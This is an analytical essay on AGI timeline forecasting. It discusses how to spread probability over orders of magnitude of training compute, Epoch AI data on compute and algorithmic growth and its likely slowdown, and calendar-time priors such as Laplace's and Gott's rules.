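Kokotajlo made the argument in a review of Joe Carlsmith's report on the risk of power-seeking AI. Carlsmith's milestone was an AI system with advanced abilities that makes plans and understands its strategic situation, which is close to AGI. Carlsmith agreed to try the exercise and considered the routes one at a time, warning that he was making up the numbers as he went along.

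He gave a 35% chance that scaled-up language models, with some further training, would be enough at +12. If they were not, he gave a 40% chance that long training on games and similar tasks would be, which adds 26 points. He thought brain scans would contribute nothing that neural networks lacked, and he gave everything else a 10% chance if the main routes failed, which adds another four points and brings the total to 65%. For +6 he gave 25%, then subtracted five points for engineering delays, leaving about 20% for such systems by 2030. He was uneasy about the exercise, partly because a trillion sounds so impressive, and wanted to know how it would have performed in earlier eras.

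Carlsmith rejected the step from 80% by +12 OOMs to 40% by +6. He read it as requiring an even spread of probability over all twelve OOMs, which is a much stronger condition than avoiding a spike near the end. After Kokotajlo sent him the drawing, Carlsmith accepted something close to the claim for a person who does assign 80% by +12. He had thought it was a general rule that the probability by +6 must always be at least half the probability by +12. Kokotajlo conceded that someone with only 55% by +12 can put fairly little probability by +6.

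Carlsmith's numbers are quite smooth. They average 4.2 percentage points per OOM up to +6 and 6.7 from there to +12, whereas the bunched curve that Kokotajlo drew rises from 3.3 to 10. The two differed mostly over how likely +12 was to be enough. Kokotajlo found it striking that the gap between 65% and his own 80% to 90% could matter so much for dates. He guessed that Carlsmith's median was near +10 and entered it into Davidson's model, in which AI speeds up AI research. The model gave about a 50% chance of a technological singularity by 2033.

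They also disagreed about how much their remaining difference mattered. Kokotajlo put about 50% on such systems by 2030 and thought Carlsmith's 20% was close enough for most decisions. Carlsmith thought the difference could well change what people should do, especially if AI is more dangerous when it arrives early. Both beliefs are smooth, so smoothness cannot settle that disagreement.

### Evidence about a large budget and belief in a small one

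The argument so far treats a person's confidence in +12 as given. It is less clear how confidence in +6 should change when someone reads about the five projects and *becomes* more confident in +12. In *Review of Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, written with Joe Collman and Jérémy Perret, Adam found the projects worrying and took Kokotajlo to be assuming that developers could reach +12 soon. The reviewers thought this assumption implausible. They said that if the most convincing routes to TAI need an unreachable amount of compute, some readers might even come to expect TAI later.

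Kokotajlo replied that he did not assume this. He was using what would happen with 12 orders of magnitude more compute to draw a conclusion about smaller increases. One reviewer admitted misreading him, but still saw no reason for the conclusion. The reviewer asked why showing how to build something for 10^12 dollars should make anyone more confident that it can be built for 10^6. A plan that works on the smaller budget would be evidence, but Kokotajlo had not supplied one.

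Kokotajlo answered with an analogy in which you overhear that a bridge is being built near his home town. You know so little about bridges that you think it could need anywhere from 10^2 to 10^9 tons of steel. You then learn that the longest bridge in the world took 450,000 tons, which Kokotajlo takes to rule out more than about 10^5 tons for the local bridge. The probability you had placed on larger amounts should spread over all the remaining amounts in proportion to their earlier probabilities, rather than pile up on 10^4 and 10^5. If you began with an even spread over the seven OOMs, the chance that the bridge needs less than 10^3 tons rises from one in seven to one in three, even though you have learned nothing about small bridges.

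Another commenter gave an example in which this reasoning fails. Somebody tosses two fair coins. The score is 1 if the first coin lands heads, 2 if the first lands tails and the second heads, and 3 if both land tails. The chances are 50%, 25% and 25%. You look at the second coin and see heads, so the score cannot be 3. Spreading the lost 25 points in proportion to the other two chances would give 67% for a 1 and 33% for a 2. The correct answer is 50% each. The second coin carries no information about the first, so all the lost probability goes to a score of 2.

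Both examples follow from Bayes' rule. Let L be the claim that a small amount is enough, and E what you have learned.

P(L | E) = P(L) × P(E | L) / P(E)

Belief in L rises only if E was more likely given L than it was overall. A small bridge is certain to need less than 10^5 tons, so P(E | L) is 1. P(E) was three in seven, so belief in L more than doubles. In the coin example, the second coin lands heads half the time whether or not the first does, so seeing it doesn't change the chance of a score of 1. If instead a referee saw both coins and answered no when asked whether the score was 3, that chance would rise to 67%. Learning only that the score is not 3 calls for the proportional adjustment, but seeing the second coin also tells you why it is not 3.

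Readers of Kokotajlo's essay learn particular reasons for thinking +12 is enough, not just that it is enough. Whether those reasons bear on +6 depends on why +6 might be enough. If +6 would be enough because 2020 methods scale better than most people expect, then +12 would certainly be enough too, and evidence for +12 should raise belief in +6. If +6 would be enough only because of a lucky combination of ideas, then the five projects, like the second coin, should not raise belief in +6.

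The commenter believed to some degree that less than about four OOMs of extra compute would be enough, and attributed perhaps 80% of that belief to unexpected combinations and 20% to straightforward scaling. Suppose somebody with that split starts out 20% confident that +6 OOMs would be enough and 50% confident that +12 would, and Kokotajlo's essay raises the +12 probability to 80%. If the +6 probability rises in proportion, it reaches 32%. If only the scaling part of it rises in proportion, it reaches about 22%, or 26% with an even split.

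Kokotajlo replied that his essay does not discuss small amounts, so he saw no reason why it should count against hypotheses in that range more than against those between +7 and +12. He added that most of what he wrote about +12 would apply almost as well to +11 or +10, which also takes probability away from the upper part of the range. The commenter agreed that anyone who finds the case for +9 as convincing as the case for +12 should lower their probability for the OOMs between them, but he expected some of that probability to move to the middle of the range and little to the lowest OOMs. He thought the right adjustment was somewhere between none and the full proportional one, but did not know where.

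Kokotajlo's earlier dates depend partly on where the added probability goes. Suppose all 30 added points go between Cotra's old 30% mark and 10^35. The median then falls at her old 38% mark, which by rough interpolation makes it about six years earlier, compared with ten under the proportional adjustment. The forecast moves even though belief in the nearest OOMs has not changed, because some of the new probability lies in OOMs that Cotra expected developers to cross in the 2040s. The commenter's objection matters much more for a forecast that ends in 2030.

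### Buying four orders of magnitude

When Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, defended Cotra's method against Yudkowsky, one participant in the discussion endorsed a more general version of the step from large to small. Under this rule of thumb, if 10^43 FLOP would be enough for some task and 10^23 would not, then, with nothing else to go on, 10^33 has about a 50% chance of being enough.

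Another participant was surprised that anyone would accept this, and proposed a test case in which the upper limit comes from brute-force evolution and the probability is spread evenly over the next twenty OOMs. Four more OOMs of compute today would then give a 20% chance of AGI, which the participant doubted. Evolutionary search is hopeless at that scale. Neural networks might succeed there, but they could also stop improving and never reach AGI at any size, so the compute that evolution needs is not an upper limit for them. It is hard to see why the probability that one method works soon should depend on exactly how much compute a different method would need.

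The defender said that 20% was a fine estimate for someone who uses only this one consideration, but that nobody would ever do that. He also gave two reasons to expect the compute needs of different methods to be related. First, a very slow algorithm shows that a problem is solvable at all, and in his experience it was routine to cut the operations needed from, say, 10^40 to 10^30. Second, the running time of one algorithm is often a useful guide to that of a very different one. His experience came mainly from conventional problems in computer science. He thought the same held for machine learning, but said he had much less data there and that the examples were less clear-cut.

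He did not think the logarithmic scale was always right either. If the lower limit were 2^(2^10) and the upper limit 2^(2^100), an even spread over OOMs would put the median at about 2^(2^99), almost at the top. He would rather guess 2^(2^50). So even the strongest advocate of the rule accepted that the sensible scale depends on the range of possibilities, and a rule that needs this sort of judgment cannot require anyone to accept 20%.

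The case against spikes does not require an even spread. Suppose a forecaster is sure that twenty more orders of magnitude (OOMs) of compute would be enough for AGI, but thinks each OOM is more likely than the last to be the one that reaches the requirement, with the probability rising steadily until the twentieth is twenty times as likely as the first. The chance that four more OOMs would be enough is then 5%, and the chance that seven would be is 13%, compared with 20% and 35% under an even spread. This distribution has no spike, and the eleventh OOM is only about twice as likely as the fifth. Someone who fails the purchase test can hold this belief and still meet Kokotajlo's demand for smoothness.

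The ramp still limits how long the forecaster can keep expecting no AGI. If developers cross seven OOMs without reaching AGI, the chance that the next seven are enough is 42%. A steeper curve would postpone the rise in probability further, but the forecaster has to justify the steepness. Squaring the weights, for example, makes the twentieth OOM 400 times as likely as the first, and the forecaster has to explain how anyone could know that. No formula determines when a curve is too steep. A forecaster who assigns a very low probability to the next few OOMs therefore needs either specific evidence against them or serious doubt that any reachable amount of compute would be enough.

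## How fast frontier compute grows and how long it can last

The calculations so far mostly assumed that frontier compute grows by 0.7 OOM a year for a decade. That rate matters as much to the compute argument as the probability per OOM, and it is far easier to measure. Epoch AI's data support it for the recent past. Growth is less likely to stay at that rate for a full decade, because about three-quarters of it comes from companies spending more on each training run.

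### The measured rate

Training compute grew slowly until about 2010. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022), which covers 121 milestone systems from 1952 to 2022, gives a doubling time of 17 to 29 months before then, or 0.12 to 0.21 OOM a year. Chips improved at about the same pace, so the growth came mostly from getting more computation for the same money. From 2010 to 2022 the doubling time was 5.6 months, or 0.7 OOM a year.

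Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a set of charts updated in November 2026, shows that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, which is again 0.7 OOM. The 90% confidence interval for this estimate is fourfold to sixfold, or 0.60 to 0.78 OOM.

Estimates of growth depend on which systems are counted. In 2024, Epoch AI studied models that ranked among the ten largest at release and found that their training compute had grown 5.3-fold a year since 2010, but 4.2-fold a year after about 2018. That analysis left out AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two Go-playing systems that DeepMind trained with exceptional amounts of compute for their time. Including them cuts growth since 2018 to 3.3-fold, or 0.52 OOM, a year. Epoch's tentative explanation for the slowdown is that experiments before 2018 were small relative to the computers available, so developers could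 scale up cheaply, but past about 10^22 FLOP they needed large dedicated clusters.

| System | Release | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | OOMs above GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3×10^23 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2×10^25 | 1.8 |
| Gemini Ultra | December 2023 | 5×10^25 | 2.2 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5×10^26 | 3.2 |

From GPT-3 to xAI's Grok 4, the compute used in the largest known training run grew by about 0.62 orders of magnitude (roughly fourfold) a year. In July 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known run. Fivefold growth a year would have raised the record to about 2.5×10^27 FLOP by then. If no larger run exists, frontier compute did not grow for a year, but developers rarely disclose how much compute they use, so one may well exist.

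### Spending, chips and run length

According to Epoch AI, the cost of a frontier training run rises 3.5-fold a year, and AI chips deliver 1.49 times as much performance per dollar each year. Together these multiply to 5.2, which accounts for the fivefold annual growth in compute. Part of the rise in cost comes from longer runs, since using the same chips for twice as long costs about twice as much. Epoch AI estimates that run length has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, so spending per month of training must have grown about 2.5-fold a year.

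| Source of growth | Factor per year | OOMs per year |
|---|---|---|
| More spending per month of training | 2.5 | 0.40 |
| Longer runs | 1.4 | 0.15 |
| More performance per dollar | 1.49 | 0.17 |
| All three | 5.2 | 0.72 |

This split is approximate because the chip figure starts in 2023 and the others in 2020. Epoch AI has also broken down the growth since 2018 by physical quantities instead of money. The number of chips in a training run rose 1.69-fold a year, the length of a run 1.53-fold and the speed of each chip 1.41-fold, so longer runs accounted for a third of the growth.

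Better chips are the only one of the three sources of growth that doesn't require companies to spend more. If the budget for each run stayed fixed, the crossing rate would fall to about 0.17 OOM a year, which is within the range for the decades before 2010.

### Better algorithms

Effective compute counts algorithmic progress as well as growth in raw FLOP. Epoch AI's central estimate is that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, a gain of 0.48 OOMs, with a range from twofold (0.30 OOMs) to sixfold (0.78 OOMs). Adding 0.48 to the 0.7 OOMs a year from raw FLOP gives about 1.2 OOMs a year. If probability is spread evenly over 20 OOMs, the share covered in a decade then rises from 35% to 60%. Uncertainty about algorithmic progress alone moves that share between 50% and 74%.

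Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated algorithmic progress differently, using the time horizon, a measure from the research organisation METR. An AI agent's time horizon is the length of the software tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need for them. They compared large and small models within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, because models in the same family share the same algorithms. The horizon rose with training compute to the power of 0.454, so ten times the compute gave a horizon about 2.8 times as long.

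Time horizons across the industry doubled every seven months between 2019 and 2025. If horizons grow as effective compute to the power 0.454, effective compute would have had to grow roughly 14-fold a year. If raw compute grew about fourfold a year, algorithms must have supplied the remaining factor of about 3.5. This is close to Epoch AI's threefold estimate, but the 95% confidence interval for the 3.5 figure runs from about twofold to 37-fold. The exponent also comes from only two model families, which may not be typical.

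### GPT-5 and the best models

The best model has not always been the one trained with the most compute. OpenAI very likely trained GPT-5, released in August 2025, with less compute than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Earlier GPT models had each used about a hundred times the compute of the one before. If GPT-5 had continued that pattern, it would have used about 10^27 FLOP, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*

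The reason was a change in how developers train language models. They first pre-train a model to predict text, then post-train it to be useful. Until 2024, pre-training typically took about a hundred times as much compute as post-training. New post-training techniques then let developers cut pre-training compute roughly tenfold without losing performance. In Epoch AI's illustration, developers could match a model that would have cost $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train by spending $20 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training. OpenAI was under pressure from competitors and lacked the time and data to apply these techniques at the scale of GPT-4.5, so it used a smaller model. Its total spending on research compute still probably rose, from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

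The conversion from OOMs to years still holds, but the record for training compute can rise without the best models using much more compute. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times its training compute, which is growth of under 0.2 OOM a year. These models were much better than GPT-4, so most of their improvement has to count as algorithmic progress. A technique that replaces nine-tenths of pre-training is worth about one OOM of effective compute, and this one arrived within months.

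Effective compute therefore grows much less smoothly than an average of 1.2 OOMs a year suggests. This unevenness matters little for a ten-year forecast but a lot for a two- or three-year one.

In September 2025 Epoch AI expected the dip to be temporary. Once post-training takes up a large part of the budget, tripling it nearly triples the cost of the whole run, so developers can no longer scale it up cheaply. Epoch AI thought growth would likely return to its earlier rate, though perhaps not for long.

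### Reinforcement learning and inference

Much of the new post-training is reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and training reinforces whatever led to correct ones. An OOM more RL compute may improve ability much less than an OOM more pre-training compute. Ord drew this conclusion in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025) from charts OpenAI published for its reasoning models.

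On a mathematics benchmark, a hundred times more inference, which is the compute a model uses while answering, raised scores from about 20% to 80%, while a hundred times more RL training raised them only from about 33% to 66%. Because scores rose about half as much with RL, matching the gain from a hundredfold increase in inference takes a 10,000-fold increase in RL. By earlier estimates, a hundredfold increase in pre-training, the usual step between GPT generations, improves a model about as much as a thousandfold increase in inference. From these figures, Ord concluded that matching that step through RL alone would take about a million times more RL compute.

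Scaling up RL was still cheap at first because it started from almost nothing. Ord estimates that developers had already scaled it up about a millionfold while at most doubling the total cost of training. Once RL uses as much compute as pre-training, as xAI indicated it did for Grok 4, another tenfold increase multiplies the total cost by 5.5. Another millionfold increase would mean replacing every chip in xAI's data centre with five data centres of the same size, and would use five years of the world's electricity.

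Total FLOP can therefore overstate progress toward a requirement stated in pre-training FLOP. By Ord's ratios, an OOM of RL is equivalent to about a third of an OOM of pre-training. Suppose a developer uses equal compute for each, then increases the total tenfold by adding only RL. RL compute grows 19-fold, or 1.3 OOMs, which is equivalent to only about 0.4 OOM of pre-training, although total compute has grown by a full OOM.

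Ord's evidence is limited because OpenAI removed the numbers from the horizontal axes of the original charts, and most of the data come from one company and a few benchmarks. Epoch AI's reply, *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), calls the RL data thin and points out that the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls fast.

Inference creates a different problem, because it adds to what a system can do without counting as training compute. If a thousandfold increase in inference can replace a hundredfold increase in training, developers could reach the same ability with a smaller training run and a much higher running cost. Many combinations of training and inference compute could then meet the requirement, so no single number describes it. A forecaster can still use a single number by limiting how much inference AGI may use, for instance by requiring AGI to cost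 no more than a human worker. Training compute is also hard to count. A developer can use a large model to write training data for a smaller one, and there is no agreed rule for whether the large model's FLOP belong to the smaller model's total.

### Money, power, chips and data

In 2024, Epoch AI examined whether training runs could keep growing about fourfold a year until 2030. It concluded that runs of up to 2×10^29 FLOP, ten thousand times the compute used to train GPT-4, would probably be feasible by then. The biggest obstacles were power and chip production, according to The Decoder's *AI scaling could increase by a factor of 10,000 by 2030*.

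That ceiling is about 2.6 OOMs above Grok 4. If developers grew their runs fivefold (0.7 OOM) a year from July 2025, they would reach it in spring 2029. If they reach it only at the end of 2030, growth averages 0.47 OOM a year, or about threefold. So even a study often cited as evidence that scaling can continue implies growth slower than 0.7 OOM a year for the rest of the decade.

Money becomes a constraint at about the same time. Grok 4 cost around $500 million to train. If costs grew 3.5-fold a year, the largest run would cost about $260 billion in mid-2030 and more than $900 billion a year later. In May 2026, Epoch AI put the world's annual capital spending on AI at close to $1 trillion, which covers far more than one company's training run. Individual companies are still expanding quickly, though. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and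 infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

Training runs will probably stop getting longer sooner. A developer who starts a long run misses out on better chips and algorithms that arrive during it, so beyond some length it is better to wait. Epoch AI estimates that length at about nine months and expects frontier runs to reach it around May 2027, with a range from August 2025 to September 2029. Without longer runs, compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold.

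In a 2025 podcast, Epoch AI's director, Sevilla, and its head of data, Edelman, said they thought growth had probably already dropped below fivefold a year and would settle at 2.5-fold to threefold once runs stopped getting longer. One reason was that developers want to release products quickly and still have a lot of work to do after pre-training. They expected a run of about 10^29 FLOP by the end of the decade, half the 2024 study's ceiling.

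Power and construction limit how soon new capacity can arrive. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the power capacity of the largest data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024 and is now close to a gigawatt, enough for about a million American homes. Epoch AI had earlier projected that, if trends continued, the leading AI supercomputer of 2030 would need 9 gigawatts and cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

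A gigawatt-scale site takes about two years to build, so the plans for early 2028 are already visible. The largest known site in November 2026, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. Meta's Hyperion should have the equivalent of 3.7 million by January 2028, a 2.5-fold increase in 14 months. Epoch AI found that computing power at the largest site had been doubling every seven months, which would have given a fourfold increase. Unannounced sites, or training runs that span several sites, could make up the difference.

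Chip production is growing more slowly than training compute. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and might reflect a lull between chip generations. Leading companies can outgrow the chip industry for a while by taking a larger share of its output. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20% to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025. If they took all of it, they would gain 0.5 to 0.7 OOM, or about one year's growth in training compute at the current rate. After that, their compute could grow only as fast as chip production, about 0.4 OOM a year.

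Shortages of data are harder to express in FLOP. Pre-training needs good text, and RL needs tasks whose results a program can check. Epoch AI lists shortages of both among the reasons training runs might not return to their earlier growth. Extra FLOP also improve a model less when data are short. Meta trained the small and large versions of Llama 3.1 on the same text, and Whitfill and colleagues found that the horizons of the largest models fell below the trend line. When they corrected for the shortage of data, a straight line fitted better.

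### What a slowdown in compute does to progress

Algorithmic progress might continue at its present pace after compute slows, which would soften the effect. Whitfill and colleagues built a model in which it doesn't. They assumed that the time horizon depends on effective compute, and that researchers improve algorithms by running experiments, which also take compute. Ideas may get harder to find as algorithms improve. In such a model, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency soon settles at a fixed multiple of the growth rate of experimental compute. Since horizons and compute both grew at steady exponential rates from 2019 to 2025, they derived

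growth rate of time horizon = γ × (1 + r) × growth rate of compute

where γ is the exponent of about 0.454, and r is how much faster or slower algorithms improve than experimental compute grows. For OpenAI, an earlier estimate puts r at about 0.95. Halving the growth of compute therefore halves the growth of the time horizon, because better algorithms slow down too. Counting the number of human researchers as a separate input changes little, since the reduction is then 45% instead of 50%.

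They applied the formula to OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute grows at about its past rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. On those projections, an AI agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-month task would arrive in 2033, compared with 2029 if the past trend continued. For 80% reliability the delay is seven years, because that milestone is further away and more of the remaining progress happens during the slowdown. If returns to compute also diminish, as their data weakly suggest, a one-week horizon arrives seven years late instead of two. All these dates use the seven-month doubling time of task horizons from 2019–2025. A faster recent pace would bring the dates forward and shorten the delays, because more of the milestones would come before the slowdown.

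The model's main assumption is that compute, not the number of researchers, limits algorithmic progress. This rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve AI so quickly that progress accelerates without more chips. Whitfill and colleagues say their forecasts hold only until such an acceleration begins, if one ever does.

### "This decade or bust"

Several writers conclude from these limits that the chance of AGI per year is unusually high now and will fall. Aschenbrenner, in an addendum subtitled "It's this decade or bust," argues that today's growth comes from gains that companies can make only once: raising spending from millions of dollars to many billions, designing chips specifically for AI, and expanding a small research field into a large one. Shulman argued in 2023 that no company can keep multiplying its budget once it uses a noticeable share of the economy's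 output. Dwarkesh Patel repeated the argument in a 2025 essay, though he added that "bust" means a lower probability per year.

The figures on chips and run length support the claim that much of the growth comes from one-off increases. *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws*, an online comment on compute trends, estimates that fast growth will end between 2029 and 2031. By then each company would have about 10 gigawatts of compute, half of it for training, and pre-training runs would grow little faster than chip price-performance. This is one commenter's estimate, but on the present trend the cost of a run would reach hundreds of billions of dollars at about the same time.

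Suppose the compute requirement is equally likely to lie anywhere in the next 20 OOMs. Suppose also that frontier compute grows 0.7 OOM a year from the start of 2027 to the end of 2030, then 0.2 OOM a year, slightly more than better chips alone would provide. Developers cover 2.8 OOMs by the end of 2030, which gives a 14% chance of AGI, and another 1.2 OOMs by the end of 2036, which adds 6 percentage points. The ten-year total is 20%, compared with 35% if growth had continued at 0.7 OOM a year. The chance of AGI arriving in a given year, if it hasn't already, falls from 3.9% in 2030 to 1.2% in 2031. The slowdown moves the median date from 2041 to 2066.

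The table adds algorithmic progress of 0.5 OOM a year, measured against the compute AGI would require with today's methods. In one case this progress slows in proportion to compute growth, as in the model by Whitfill and colleagues, and in the other it stays at 0.5 OOM a year.

| Assumption | Chance by end of 2030 | Chance by end of 2036 | Chance per year before and after the slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
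| Raw compute only, no slowdown | 14% | 35% | 3.5%, then 3.5% |
| Raw compute only, slowdown | 14% | 20% | 3.5%, then 1.0% |
| Algorithms slow with compute | 24% | 34% | 6.0%, then 1.7% |
| Algorithms keep their pace | 24% | 45% | 6.0%, then 3.5% |

In every row with a slowdown, the yearly chance is highest before 2031, so the claim about timing holds. How far the chance then drops depends mainly on whether algorithms need growing amounts of compute to keep improving. But the slogan also implies that AGI will probably come this decade if it comes soon at all, and the table doesn't support that, since at least 76% of the probability lies after 2030 in every row. Even at 1.2 OOMs a year, the chance of AGI by the end of 2030 exceeds one half only if the whole remaining range is narrower than 9.6 OOMs.

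The date of the slowdown also depends partly on AI companies' revenue. Sevilla and Edelman thought it plausible that this revenue would double every year until 2030 and reach several hundred billion dollars a year, which could pay for training runs that look unaffordable today. Counting only raw compute, each additional year of fast growth after 2030 adds 2.5 percentage points to the ten-year probability. If developers manage only threefold growth a year until the end of 2030, as Epoch AI's feasibility ceiling implies, the chance by that date is about 10% instead of 14%.

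## Spreading ignorance over calendar time instead

All of these probabilities start from ignorance about how many FLOP AGI requires. A critic can accept every measurement of compute growth and still object to that starting point. If we know nothing about how hard AGI is, the critic argues, no decade deserves special weight, so a method that gives this decade several times the chance of the 2040s must rely on some additional knowledge.

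Aschenbrenner held something like this view before he changed his mind, and Tom Davidson states a version of it in his 2021 report for Coefficient Giving. The only model Davidson can think of that would have given very different results from his own is one that picked out 2020 to 2036 as "a period of significantly enhanced or dampened probability of AGI". He thinks nobody in deep uncertainty could reasonably adopt such a model. He also thinks it would be unreasonable to consider AGI ten times as likely to arrive in the 2050s as in the 2060s. An even spread over OOMs can come close to that ratio. On Aschenbrenner's growth figures, it would give this decade at least six times the probability of a decade of Moore's law. Davidson does not go as far as the critic, though, since one of his own models counts progress in FLOP.

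The objection needs no theory of AI, only a rule for events that have not happened yet.

### Rules for an event that has not happened yet

Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow, in the view of someone who knows only that it has risen on each of N days so far. He treated each day as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and began by considering every value of that chance between 0 and 1 equally likely. After N sunrises in a row, the chance of another is (N + 1)/(N + 2). This is Laplace's rule of succession, and the same reasoning works for a run of failures. If n years of research have not produced AGI, the chance that the next year will is 1/(n + 2), and the chance that one of the next m years will is

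P = m / (n + m + 1)

AI research conventionally dates from a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College, so n is 70 in 2026. The chance of AGI within ten years is then 10/81, or about 12%.

Davidson shows why this is a poor model of research. Under the rule, the people at Dartmouth should have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving within a year and a 91% chance within ten years. These figures also depend on the length of a trial, which is arbitrary. With two-year trials, the chance of AGI in the first decade is 83%, and with monthly trials it is 99%.

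Jaime Sevilla and Ege Erdil of Epoch AI proposed a time-invariant version of the rule, which does not depend on the length of a trial. For an event that has never happened in a period T, the chance that it happens in the next period t is

P = t / (T + t)

As the trials get shorter, Laplace's formula approaches t/(T + t), where T is the time already spent searching and t is the length of the future period. Only the ratio of t to T matters, so years and months give the same answer. After 70 years of AGI research, the formula gives a 12.5% probability (10/80) of AGI in the next 10 years. It still fails at the start of the search, when T is zero and every future period, however short, gets a probability of 100%.

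The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott derived the same formula in a different way. He assumed that the moment at which you observe something is a random point in its total lifetime. The chance that it lasts for at least another Y times its current age is then 1/(1 + Y). Gott saw the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old, and by this rule it had an even chance of standing for between 2⅔ and 24 more years. It fell 20 years later. People also call this the Lindy rule, especially when they use it to argue that whatever has lasted a long time will probably last a long time more. The search for AGI has lasted 70 years, so Gott's rule gives an even chance that it goes on for at least another 70, until 2096.

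Davidson distrusts this reasoning and gives the example of a building that has stood for a month. Nobody would guess that it has about another month left, because we know most buildings last longer. We also know ambitious research projects seldom succeed quickly, so a rule based only on elapsed time makes success look too near. This error shrinks as failures accumulate, and it is small once a search has lasted much longer than anyone first expected.

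### Why indifference gives more than one answer

Laplace's uniform starting belief applies the older principle of indifference, under which possibilities get equal probability when we have no reason to favour any of them. This is easy for the six faces of a die, but when the possibilities vary continuously, the forecaster must first choose which quantity to spread the probability over.

Bas van Fraassen, a philosopher of science, illustrates the problem with a factory that makes cubes with sides of up to one foot. If all side lengths are equally likely, the chance that the next cube has a side of half a foot or less is one half. But a half-foot cube has faces of a quarter of a square foot, so if all face areas up to one square foot are equally likely, the chance is a quarter. If all volumes are equally likely, it is an eighth. Somebody who knows nothing else about the factory has no reason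 to prefer one of these answers to the others.

A forecaster of AGI faces the same choice between years, FLOP and OOMs. We can compare them by applying Gott's rule to each, but for OOMs we need to know where the search began. In the Coefficient Giving report, Davidson starts from the computation one dollar would have bought in 1956. He estimates that the price of computation fell by 11 OOMs between then and 2020, when OpenAI trained GPT-3 with 3×10^23 FLOP for about $4.6 million. That is 6.5×10^16 FLOP per dollar in 2020, which implies about 650,000 FLOP (10^5.8) per dollar in 1956. Grok 4, at 5×10^26 FLOP, is 20.9 OOMs above this starting point.

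| Quantity | Amount so far | Added in the next ten years | Chance of AGI in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | 70 | 10 | 12.5% |
| OOMs of frontier compute, at 0.7 a year | 21 | 7 | 25% |
| Total research done, growing 11% a year | all research to date | 1.8 times that | 65% |
| FLOP in the largest run | 5×10^26 | 5×10^33 | over 99.9999% |

The last row is absurd. Gott's rule applied to FLOP gives a 50% chance that doubling the record will be enough for AGI, but developers have doubled the record about 69 times since 1956 without producing it. The row for total research has a similar fault, since it would have made AGI likely within several earlier periods of fast growth.

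That leaves 12.5% for years and 25% for OOMs. Gott's rule gives a higher chance when applied to OOMs only because frontier compute now grows more than twice as fast as its long-run average, which is 21 OOMs in 70 years, or 0.3 a year. At that average rate, the next decade would add three OOMs, and the rule would give 3/24, which is again 12.5%. With the slowdown after 2030 described earlier, the decade adds four OOMs and the chance is 16%.

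The starting point of the OOM scale is a guess, but modest errors in it change the estimate little. Starting from $100 of computation instead of $1 raises the 25% to 27%. A much later start matters more, and Davidson considers two for someone who might think that failures on weak early computers reveal nothing about AGI. One is the year 2000, roughly when a billion dollars could first buy machines as fast as a human brain. Gott's rule then gives 10/36, or 28%, for the next ten years. The other is 10^21 FLOP, about what a brain performs in two weeks, because developers would probably need to run an AGI for at least that long to find and fix its faults. Grok 4 is 5.7 OOMs above that level, so the chance of reaching AGI within seven more OOMs is 55%.

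These two late starts are different events. At recent growth rates, training runs would have passed 10^21 FLOP around the end of 2016. If the count of years also begins then, Gott's rule gives 10/20, or 50%, and the difference between years and OOMs almost disappears because frontier compute has grown fairly steadily since 2016.

### What a flat calendar prior implies about FLOP

The change-of-variables rule also works in reverse, converting a probability per year into a probability per OOM. If a forecaster gives AGI a flat 1% chance every year, dividing that 1% by the crossing rate gives the probability they assign to each OOM.

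| Period | OOMs crossed per year | Implied probability per OOM |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2010 | 0.12 to 0.21 | 5% to 8% |
| Recent trend | 0.7 | 1.4% |
| After a slowdown to chip improvements alone | about 0.2 | 5% |

According to this forecaster, the OOM developers are crossing now is between a third and a sixth as likely to contain the compute requirement as one they crossed in the 1980s. Once growth slows, each OOM becomes three or four times as likely to contain it as an OOM is now. The forecaster is committed to these ratios even if they haven't thought about FLOP.

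Assigning the same probability to every year is absurd if the compute requirement is a fact about how hard the problem is. Suppose companies announce that they will double the rate at which they scale up compute. A forecaster who keeps 1% for every year must now halve the probability of each OOM ahead, although the announcement contains no information about how much compute AGI needs.

Kokotajlo's Compute Fairy thought experiment is a useful test of whether a forecaster really believes the calendar prior. The fairy gives researchers twelve extra OOMs of compute but only the years 2016 to 2020 to use them. A forecaster with a flat 1% a year should put the chance of TAI in that time at about 5%. The answers described in earlier sections ranged from 50% to 90%. Those respondents had already accepted that compute matters, so their answers don't refute a committed sceptic. But someone whose own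 answer is much above 5% doesn't really believe that calendar time is what matters.

The implied pattern would be reasonable if AGI depended on an idea that is as likely to come in a decade of small computers as in a decade of large ones. Each OOM would then get probability only for the time developers take to cross it, so an OOM that takes 17 months would get less than one that takes six years. A forecaster who cannot tell whether AGI's arrival depends on time in this way or on compute may reasonably average the two approaches. Equal weights on Gott's rule in years and in OOMs give a 19% chance of AGI in the next ten years, or 14% with the slowdown.

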